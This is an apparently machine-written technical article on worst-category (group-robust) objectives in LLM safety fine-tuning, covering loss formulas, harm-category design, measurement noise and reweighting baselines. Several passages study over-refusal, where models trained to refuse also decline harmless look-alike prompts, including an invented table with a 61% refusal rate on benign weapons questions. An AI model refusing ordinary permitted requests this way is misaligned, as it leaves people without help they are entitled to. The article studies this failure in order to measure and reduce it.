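# Training language models on their worst-performing harm category: group-robust objectives in safety fine-tuning

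## Average loss and worst-category loss in safety training

Before safety fine-tuning begins, a language model has already been trained on a very large body of text and can write fluently on most subjects, including dangerous ones. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it declines requests for help with fraud or weapons and answers a question about suicide with care. This training usually minimizes the average loss over all examples, where the loss measures how far the model is from the desired output on each one. Group-robust objectives instead minimize the loss on whichever part of the data currently has the highest loss. In safety work those parts are usually harm categories, meaning classes of harmful request or action such as fraud or self-harm. Whether minimizing the loss on the worst category produces a safer model than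 minimizing the average loss is an open empirical question.

### Imitating a safe answer, or preferring one

The simpler form of safety fine-tuning is imitation. The developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a safe answer (usually a refusal), and mixes these pairs into a larger set of ordinary instructions and answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the target answer. The loss on one example is

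$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the target answer with its $n$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss; a token to which it gave probability one half adds about 0.69. Average-loss training, also known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the parameters that minimize the mean over all $N$ training examples:

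$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A small amount of safety data can train a model to refuse most harmful prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused about 75%.

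Imitation needs one good answer per prompt. The other common form of safety fine-tuning needs two answers and a judgement about which is better. The standard method used to be reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model on such judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs. For safety data the preferred answer is the safe one and the rejected answer the harmful one, and *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) writes the loss accordingly:

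$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \sigma\!\big(\beta\,[\,d_j(y_j^s) - d_j(y_j^h)\,]\big), \qquad d_j(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_j) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_j)$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs, and pair $j$ consists of a prompt $x_j$, a safe answer $y_j^s$ and a harmful answer $y_j^h$. $d_j(y)$ is the log of the ratio of answer $y$'s probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally after supervised fine-tuning. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

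$d_j(y)$ is positive for an answer that has become more likely since the start of training and negative for one that has become less likely. The loss is small when $d_j$ is much higher for the safe answer than for the harmful one. At the first step the two models are identical, so $d_j$ is zero for every answer and every pair in every category has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of the model's distance from the reference. The best model under that objective assigns each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, divided by a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus another term that depends only on the prompt. They then assume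 the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between the answers' rewards. The prompt term cancels in the difference, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$.

### How the average weights the categories

Measuring how training affects each kind of harm requires sorting the data into categories, and researchers can use existing lists. BeaverTails, a data set of about 330,000 human-annotated prompts and answers, has 14 safety categories, one of which covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) took 4,200 training examples from each of the three most frequent categories. The hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, includes defamation, privacy violation, sexual content and several types of crime. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded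 in Capability* (2026) judges model answers with a classifier built for that taxonomy. Any subset of the data that a robust objective tracks separately, such as a harm category, is called a group.

Suppose the data fall into $K$ categories, category $k$ has $n_k$ examples, and $L_k(\theta)$ is the mean loss on them. Then the average loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, L_k(\theta)$$

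so each category counts in proportion to its number of examples. Nobody has to choose these weights. They follow from how much data the developer happened to collect.

An invented data set of 1,000 harmful requests makes the effect concrete.

| Category | Examples | Share of data | Mean loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 700 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Self-harm | 250 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
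| Weapons | 50 | 5% | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | | 0.49 |

The average loss is 0.49. The worst-category loss, the largest of the three category means, is 1.20, for weapons. Halving the weapons loss to 0.60 would lower the average by 0.03, while cutting the fraud loss from 0.40 to 0.35 would lower it by 0.035. An objective based only on the average therefore favors the small improvement on fraud over the large one on weapons.

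Many implementations of supervised fine-tuning average the loss over tokens rather than examples, so a category's weight depends on the length of its answers as well as their number. If the fraud and self-harm answers above were each 100 tokens long and the weapons refusals 20, weapons would hold about 1% of the total weight instead of 5%. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured how uneven token counts can get, though they grouped tokens by their role within an answer rather than by harm category. On a legal question-answering data set, citation strings took up 81% of the loss weight and the actual answers 5%.

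A language model can perform poorly on text that makes up a small share of its training data. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) compared a model trained only on Yelp reviews with one trained on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire. On reviews, the first model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 32, and the second had a perplexity of 43.

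*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined which safe answers a model loses when someone later fine-tunes it on other data, some of it harmful. The model forgot far fewer examples than it kept. The paper's explanation is that, under average-loss training, the gradients of the larger group (the directions in which its examples push the parameters) dominate those of the smaller. The two groups are "vulnerable" and "invulnerable" examples rather than harm categories, so the paper supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that it affects rare harm categories.

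### The worst-category objective

Worst-category training looks for the parameters that make the largest category loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} L_k(\theta)$$

The inner maximum selects the category on which a given model has the highest loss, and the outer minimum selects the model whose highest category loss is lowest. The formula also works when $L_k$ is the DPO loss on the pairs in category $k$. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues define that version in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), mainly for groups of people with different preferences, but they say the groups can also be topics or tasks.

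The two objectives can rank two models differently. Suppose further training on the same three categories could end at either of two models. One has losses of 0.30 on fraud, 0.60 on self-harm and 2.00 on weapons. The other has 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. The averages are 0.46 and about 0.59, so average-loss training favours the first model, even though its weapons loss has gone up by two thirds. The worst-category losses are 2.00 and 0.80, so worst-category training favours the second. The second model, however, is worse than the starting point on fraud, which makes up 70% of the data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-category objective may be too conservative and may reduce average performance.

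There is another way to write the same objective, and training algorithms use it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{q \in \Delta_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k L_k(\theta)$$

The category weights $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $\Delta_K$ is the set of all such lists of weights. The formula describes a two-player game in which one player chooses the model's parameters to minimize the weighted loss and the other chooses the category weights to maximize it.

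The two forms are equivalent because a weighted average of the category losses is at most the largest loss, and equals it when all the weight is on that category. For the losses in the table, weighting by data share gives 0.49, weights of one third each give 0.73, and putting all the weight on weapons gives the maximum, 1.20. Since the largest weighted average equals the worst-category loss for every model, minimizing either one over models gives the same result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) explains this using linear programming. The weighted average is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, where one group has all the weight. If two categories tie for worst, any split of the weight between them gives the same value.

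The game form is useful in practice because it lets the category weights change gradually. With the plain maximum, each step would train only on the category with the highest estimated loss, and noise in the estimates could change that category at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead raise the weights of high-loss groups a little at each step, and they report that this matters for stability.

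The same inequality is also the main argument for the objective. A developer rarely knows in what proportions users will send each kind of request. If they send only weapons requests, the average loss on those requests is 1.20, even though the overall average is 0.49. The average loss on any mixture cannot exceed the worst-category loss, so lowering the worst-category loss lowers an upper bound for every mixture. This guarantee covers only mixtures of the categories in the data, and it assumes that the requests users send in each category resemble its training examples.

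Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, roughly meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, some fixed weighting of the categories gives the same solution as minimizing the worst-category loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for the non-convex case they give a counterexample with two data points. The robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

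Solving the game also does not necessarily equalize loss across categories, because an easy category can stay below the maximum loss. Chen and colleagues say that the optimum gives every group the same objective value, but that holds only if lowering the worst group's loss means raising the others'.

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes loss under the worst of a set of possible data distributions. It developed in operations research, and both 2019 papers cite 2013 work by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Early versions allowed almost any shift away from the training data, which tends to produce models that prepare for implausible cases. In 2018 Hu and colleagues restricted the shifts to changes in the proportions of known groups. Oren and colleagues applied this approach to topics in language modelling, where robustness to arbitrary sets of sentences would have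 meant preparing for ungrammatical ones. Sagawa and colleagues applied it, under the name group DRO, to groups in image classification and in judging whether one sentence contradicts another. They also found that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Once every group's training loss is near zero, the worst-group objective has almost nothing left to improve, even if the model still fails on new examples from the rare group. They addressed this by stopping the network from fitting the data so closely.

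### Low loss and safe behaviour

Developers care about a model's unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it declines. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, the corresponding measure is the safe action rate, the share of test tasks in which it takes no harmful step. Training uses loss as a proxy for these rates because an algorithm can follow the gradient of the loss, but loss can be a very poor proxy.

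In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a DPO-type preference-learning method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability moves to other answers. In a toy experiment with a single prompt, Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of what it lost went to "Yes". In the safety training, the drop in refusals came mainly from pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs from the data lessened it.

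*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that when the reference model favours the rejected answer, a model can reach a low DPO loss while still preferring that answer. Suppose the reference model makes the harmful answer 100 times as likely as the safe one, and training cuts that to twice as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair is only about 0.02, even though the model still favours the harmful answer. A weapons category full of such pairs would appear to be the safest in the data, so a worst-category objective would move weight away from it.

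Supervised loss is an imperfect way to compare the safety of categories because some text is harder to predict, however well the model has learned. Oren and colleagues found that a robust objective on the raw loss concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, and they corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty. Safety data probably have the same problem. A careful reply to someone in distress can take many forms, while a stock refusal to a fraudster takes few, so the self-harm category could have a higher loss than fraud even if the model is no less safe there.

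A loss computed only on harmful requests does not measure over-refusal. The models that Lu and colleagues trained to refuse harmful prompts also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The paper traces this to the similarity between the two kinds of prompt inside the model, so a training step that raises refusal on one also raises it on the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) scores over-refusal and harmful compliance separately because a single refusal rate mixes them up. If the weapons category contains only harmful requests, a model can lower its loss there by refusing everything that mentions a weapon, and worst-category training strengthens that push when it gives the category extra weight. Splitting the category into harmful and benign requests, and tracking each as its own group, at least gives the objective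 a loss that rises when the model refuses a benign question from a hunter or a historian.

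## Choosing the harm categories and measuring the gap between them

Worst-category training can only correct a gap between categories the developer has defined, so before training, the developer has to choose them and check whether the current model is less safe in one than in the others. But categories narrow enough to expose a weakness often contain too few examples to measure it.

### Coarse and fine categories

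The weapons category in the earlier example had 50 examples and a mean loss of 1.20. Suppose 40 of them concern firearms, with a mean loss of 0.50, and 10 concern explosives, with a mean loss of 4.00. The category mean is still (40 × 0.50 + 10 × 4.00)/50 = 1.20. Training can lower that mean by improving the firearms answers while the explosives answers stay as bad as they were.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue for fine categories in *SORRY-Bench*. They merged the category lists of ten earlier safety data sets and split vague headings such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then sorted the existing prompts into the new list, and four of the researchers read every prompt that didn't fit and revised the list until they agreed that it was complete, with 44 categories. They point out that the meaning of a coarse heading can vary by place.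 For example, hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. Fine categories also let a developer leave out whatever it considers acceptable, such as legal advice.

SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts per category, so a perfect score on one category is weak evidence of safety. A model that answers unsafely 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers to ten prompts. Telling a true unsafe response rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 prompts per category, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

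Small categories also cause problems in training. If each training step uses 32 random examples, a category with 5% of the data is missing from about one step in five, and a category with 1% is missing from nearly three in four. A workable compromise is to train on a few broad categories, test on finer ones, and split a broad category only when one of its parts clearly performs worse and has enough examples to be its own category.

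Some requests fit several categories. A script for talking a suicidal person out of their savings is both fraud and self-harm. The developer can rank the categories and file each request under the highest one that applies, or count the request in all of them. Counting it in all of them still works with the worst-category objective, but the request then pulls harder on the model. With category weights $q_k$ and category sizes $n_k$, example $i$ has the weight

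$$w_i = \sum_{k \,:\, i \in k} \frac{q_k}{n_k}$$

With each category weighted one third and the sizes from the running example, a request filed only under fraud counts for 0.0005, and one filed under both fraud and self-harm counts for 0.0018, nearly four times as much.

### A separate group for harmless look-alikes

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe response rate of zero in every category, so each category also needs its own harmless requests. These have to resemble the harmful ones. For example, a harmless request might ask about taking a hunting rifle on a train.

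Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the gradients of three types of training example in Llama-2-7B-Chat: harmful requests, plainly harmless requests, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The gradients of plainly harmless requests had little in common with those of harmful requests, while the gradients of the mistakenly refused requests overlapped with them much more.

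That overlap matters even when every label is correct. Take a look-alike prompt and let $m$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. Let $g'$ be the gradient of the loss with the refusal as the target, $g$ the gradient with the helpful answer as the target, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of the harmful examples. One training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes $m$ by approximately

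$$\eta\,\langle g' - g,\; \bar g\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. The harmful examples all teach refusal, so $\bar g$ matches $g'$ better than $g$, and $m$ rises. The model drifts towards refusing the look-alike although no example told it to. Extra weight on a harmful category makes $\bar g$ larger and the drift faster. The gradient measurements come from very few models, but the formula holds for any model and a small enough step.

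Giving each of three categories a look-alike group makes six groups, so the demands on data double.

### Why the worst measured category looks worse than it is

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to exactly 10% of harmful requests in each of ten categories, so there is no gap between them. A tester sends 50 prompts per category and reports the worst result. Each category yields 5 unsafe answers on average, but the count varies by chance. The probability that one category yields at most 7 is 0.878, so the probability that all ten do is 0.878 to the power of ten, or about 0.27. In the other 73% of such tests, at least one category yields 8 or more unsafe answers, a measured rate of 16% or higher.

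The same reasoning, applied to every possible count, gives the average of the worst measured rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \hat p_k\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\big(1 - F(m)^K\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per category, $K$ the number of categories, $\hat p_k$ the measured rate in category $k$, and $F(m)$ the probability that a single category shows at most $m$ unsafe answers. For 50 prompts and ten categories, the sum is 8.45 and the average worst rate is about 17%. With 44 categories of ten prompts each, as in SORRY-Bench, a model with a true rate of 10% in every category would have a measured worst-category rate of about 35%.

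This happens with any data because the largest of several measured rates is at least as large as each of them, so on average it is at least as large as the highest true rate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed the same for the usual summaries of performance gaps between demographic groups, such as the difference or ratio between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every summary overstated the true gap, and the error grew with the number of groups.

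The simplest remedy is to test more prompts per category. In the ten-category example, the average worst measured rate falls from 17% with 50 prompts per category to about 13% with 200 and 12% with 500. The excess over the true rate shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

The confidence intervals here are Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples. Five unsafe answers out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. The ordinary interval is too narrow for a category that the tester singled out because it came last. In the example, at least one category gives 10 or more unsafe answers out of 50 in 22% of tests. Ten unsafe answers give an ordinary interval of 11% to 33%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. Dividing the permitted error of 5% among the ten categories widens the interval to 9% to 39%, which includes the true rate.

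The bootstrap is a popular shortcut that draws new samples from the test results and recomputes the summary each time. It fails here because the measured rates already contain chance variation and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and used the variance between groups as the summary. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero. Their corrected version, which subtracts the expected contribution of both rounds of sampling, contained it 99.7% of the time. They also trained a classifier on census data to predict who has a high income. Its true positive rate (the share of high earners it correctly identified) seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but neither difference was statistically significant after the correction.

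Repeated seeds help with only part of the noise. A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. If prompt $i$ gets an unsafe answer with probability $p_i$ and the tester samples $s$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{s}\right)$$

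Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. If every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer, taking ten samples per prompt instead of one cuts the standard error on 50 prompts from 4.2 points to 1.3. If five prompts always fail and 45 never do, the extra samples don't reduce the standard error, and only adding prompts will. Results also vary with the training seed, which sets the order of the examples among other things, so a claim about a training method needs several models trained with different seeds.

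The tester can also pick the worst category on one half of the prompts and score it on the other half. In the ten-category example this gives 10% on average, which is correct, because the prompts used for scoring played no part in the choice. When a real gap exists, however, the score tends to be too low. Suppose nine categories have a true rate of 10% and one has 20%. With 25 prompts per category in each half, the tester picks the bad category only about half the time, so the score averages 15%. The plain maximum over all 50 prompts averages 21%, close to the truth. Reporting both numbers is sensible, since one tends to be too high and the other too low.

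These errors distort comparisons between training methods. If a model's true rate is 10% in every category, its highest measured rate averages 17%. If one category's true rate is 20% instead, the average is 21%. A robust method that removed this ten-point gap would appear to lower the worst rate by only about four points. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and see an improvement that didn't happen. A developer might measure 17% in a category, train with more weight on it, and get 10% on fresh prompts, even though the true rate was 10% all along and the training did nothing. Developers can avoid this by choosing the category from the old model's results on a development set, then scoring both the old and new models on new prompts in that category and all the others.

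### Gaps that researchers have measured

Some gaps between harm categories are far too large to be noise. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests three versions of Mistral-Large on *HarmBench*, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The most compliant version complied with 35% of requests overall, but its rate ranged from 4% for harassment and bullying (1 of 25) to 72% for misinformation (47 of 65). The 95% intervals for these two categories, roughly 1–20% and 60–82%, do not overlap. For miscellaneous harms, the model complied with 5 of 22 requests, and the interval of 10–43% is too wide for the category's rank to mean much.

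Models with similar overall unsafe rates can have different weak points. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports overall rates of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 31.5% for Grok 4, but GPT-4o did worse on requests about illegal activity (42% against 23%) and better on sexual content (29% against 41%). A model with a low overall rate can still be clearly weak in one category, as Muse Spark 1.2 was on psychological harm in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that take in sound and images.

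Developers shouldn't assume that a gap exists, because other results show much less unevenness. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, tested models with adversarial prompts in seven broad categories, and average unsafe rates ranged only from 18% to 24%. Illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate but the highest rate of answers that someone could readily act on (13%), so the "worst" category depends on the definition of failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes refusal rates on another benchmark, AIR 2024, as broadly similar across categories.

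Safety training can raise the average refusal rate while the rate on the worst-performing part of the data stays much lower. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 130 examples, 100 of them refusals, and compared several wordings of the same safety rules. The table gives refusal rates on 320 HarmBench requests before training and after training with the most effective wording. The columns show types of request, not harm categories. "Contextual" requests come with additional material, and "copyright" requests ask for protected text.

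| Model | Standard (159) | Contextual (81) | Copyright (80) | All (320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% → 98% | 47% → 85% | 10% → 16% | 58% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% → 94% | 46% → 57% | 10% → 53% | 59% → 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84% → 98% | 37% → 90% | 0% → 23% | 51% → 77% |

Copyright had the lowest refusal rate of any harm type in all three models, both before and after training. Llama's overall refusal rate rose by nearly 17 points, but the gap between its best and worst harm types grew from 77 points to 82. Even Gemma's refusal rate for copyright is slightly overstated, because some of the answers counted as refusals only ask the user to supply the passage.

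Rather than a success rate, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs before half of the harmful requests succeed. In a version of Qwen3-4B with dedicated safety training, harassment and bullying took the most computation of HarmBench's six categories, about five times as much as cybercrime, which took the least. The true spread may be smaller, because each category had about 33 requests on average, and Lum and colleagues found that the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates overstates the spread.

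Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven training data are the likely reason. They cite Xie and colleagues, who found more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. But Xie and colleagues counted prompts in data sets for testing models, so their finding is not evidence about the data that trained Qwen3-4B. The suggestion may well be right, since training sets can be far more uneven. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a data set for training models that screen content, has 14,264 entries on dangerous information and 259 on defamation, a ratio of 55 to 1.

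### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap that remains after the sampling checks can come from too few training examples, requests that are harder to handle, an unclear policy, or wrong labels. Giving the category extra weight is reasonable when it has too few examples, and sometimes when its requests are harder. Extra weight does not help when the policy is unclear or the labels are wrong, and it may make the results worse.

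To test whether a shortage of examples causes the gap, the developer can shrink a category that does well and train again. In the running example, the developer would cut fraud from 700 examples to 50. If fraud then becomes about as unsafe as weapons, quantity explains most of the gap, and the developer can add weapons data or put more weight on the existing data. A very low loss on the 50 training examples with a high loss on new ones also points to a shortage, because the model has memorized the small set. In that case, extra weight does little and new examples help more.

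If fraud still does well with 50 examples, the weapons requests are probably harder. The difficulty may come from their wording rather than their subject. Xie and colleagues rewrote their prompts in 20 ways and tested eight models on them. Using technical terms made every model comply more often, by 8 to 19 points. A model could therefore do worse on a cybercrime category just because its prompts are full of jargon. Rewriting both categories' prompts in the same plain style and testing again separates the effect of style from that of subject. If style accounts for the gap, the training set needs more examples in the harder style.

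Policy gaps arise where developers disagree or have not decided. Most of the 56 models Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice freely, while Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every such request. Earlier GPT versions mostly refused to give advice on adult topics, but GPT-4o mostly gave it, in line with rules OpenAI published in May 2024. Counting those answers as unsafe produces a "gap" that the developer intended. Zhang's copyright result may have a related cause, because the twelve safety rules behind the training data do not mention copyright.

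A contradictory policy also creates a loss that more training cannot remove. If half of a set of near-identical requests have a refusal as the target answer and the other half have a helpful answer, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on that choice. A worst-category objective could keep adding weight to this category without ever bringing that loss down. The solution is to settle the rule, or to split the category where the rule changes.

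Two careful people can test whether a policy is clear by labeling the same requests independently and then discussing the cases where they differ. If they still disagree after rereading the rules, the policy is unclear, but if they quickly agree that one label was a slip, the fault is in the labeling. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) used agreement in this way to study services that tell advertisers which news stories are unsuitable for their brands, treating low agreement in a category as a sign that its definition needs work. The categories "Adult" and "Sexual Content" should have matched closely, but 155 articles were rated safe in one and unsafe in the other, while only 24 were rated unsafe in both.

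Labels can be wrong in the test as well as in the training data. Most tests use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful, and judges miss some kinds of harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), most pairs of automated judges agreed only moderately, with several pairs scoring 0.47 or 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. If ShieldGemma were the only judge, a model's weakest category could be an artifact of the judge. Zhang had two judges label every answer, then settled their disagreements by hand, making 1,107 decisions with the models' names hidden.

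Errors in the category label tend to make the gap between categories look smaller. Suppose the true unsafe response rate is 40% on weapons and 10% on fraud, but a fifth of the prompts that a classifier labels "weapons" are really about fraud. The measured weapons rate is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies the general problem for demographic groups whose membership analysts have to infer, and derives formulas for how far the measured rates can be off.

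### Reporting safety together with over-refusal

Across 21 open-weight models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench benchmark and complied with 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were both below 1%. A model can therefore keep both rates low, so a robust method that improves one by worsening the other should not be treated as making a necessary tradeoff.

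This comparison uses invented numbers to show what a report should contain. Each cell gives the unsafe response rate on harmful requests, then the over-refusal rate on similar but harmless requests in the same category.

| Category | Average-loss model | Worst-category model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6% / 4% | 5% / 6% |
| Self-harm | 9% / 8% | 8% / 12% |
| Weapons | 22% / 5% | 3% / 61% |
| Worst | 22% / 8% | 8% / 61% |

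Worst-category training cut the highest unsafe-response rate of any category from 22% to 8%, but the model achieved this by refusing most harmless questions about weapons. Averages over categories would show the increase in over-refusal but not which category it came from. A full report also includes the number of prompts and a confidence interval for every cell, how the tester chose the worst category, and the name of the judge.

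The harmless look-alikes have to come from the same categories as the harmful requests, because general over-refusal benchmarks disagree with one another. Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless requests on OR-Bench but under 2% on XSTest, another benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. General tests of ability can't replace the look-alikes either. Zhang argues that steady scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, rule out over-refusal as the explanation for the gains. But those tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so a model could score well on them and still over-refuse.

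Refusal rates must also be calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests in every category. If 90% of the weapons prompts are harmful but only half of the fraud prompts are, the raw refusal rates are 86% and 50%, and the model seems much stricter about weapons. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* corrects for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate using the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

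Two judges from different model families gave almost identical over-refusal rates across models (r = 0.99), but their harmful compliance rates correlated weakly (r = 0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, one judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%. It is hard to attribute a change in the unsafe response rate to the training method when the change is smaller than the difference between two judges.

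A category's failure rate also doesn't measure how often users make such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* takes frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where sexual content appears in about 5.9% of conversations and self-harm in 0.05%. If the model failed on 1% of each, a million conversations would produce about 590 failures on sexual content and 5 on self-harm. A prevalence-weighted average measures this expected volume, while a worst-category figure protects against a change in what users ask for. A developer who reports only the worst category should say which of the two matters for the product, and whether 5 failures on self-harm could outweigh 590 on sexual content.

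## Baselines to beat: average loss, balanced sampling and fixed weights

A developer who finds a real gap between categories can often narrow it without a worst-category objective, by sampling the categories in different proportions or multiplying each example's loss by a fixed weight for its category. Either change takes a few lines of code and adds almost no computation to training. A worst-category method has to outperform these options as well as average-loss training, which is easy to beat when the categories differ greatly in size.

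### How each scheme sets the weights

Average-loss training on the data as it comes gives category $k$ the weight $n_k/N$. Balanced sampling ignores the sizes. For each draw it picks one of the $K$ categories with equal probability and then one example at random from that category. Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss of each example by a constant that is larger for smaller categories:

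$$L_{\text{inv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{k(i)}\,\ell_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $k(i)$ is its category. The right-hand side is the unweighted mean of the category losses, which equals the expected loss under balanced sampling.

In the running example the weights are 0.48 for fraud, 1.33 for self-harm and 6.67 for weapons. Each weapons example counts 14 times as much as a fraud example, and the weighted loss is (0.40 + 0.60 + 1.20)/3 = 0.73 instead of 0.49.

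Capping keeps at most $c$ randomly chosen examples from each category and discards the rest, so category $k$ has $m_k = \min(n_k, c)$ examples and the weight $m_k / \sum_j m_j$. One common compromise between the raw proportions and full balance gives each example a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, so a weapons example counts 3.7 times as much as a fraud example. The table compares the schemes on the running example.

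| Scheme | Examples kept | Weight on fraud | Weight on self-harm | Weight on weapons | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1,000 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.49 |
| Cap at 250 | 550 | 45% | 45% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Square-root weights | 1,000 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.58 |
| Balanced sampling or inverse-frequency weights | 1,000 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Cap at 50 | 150 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 |

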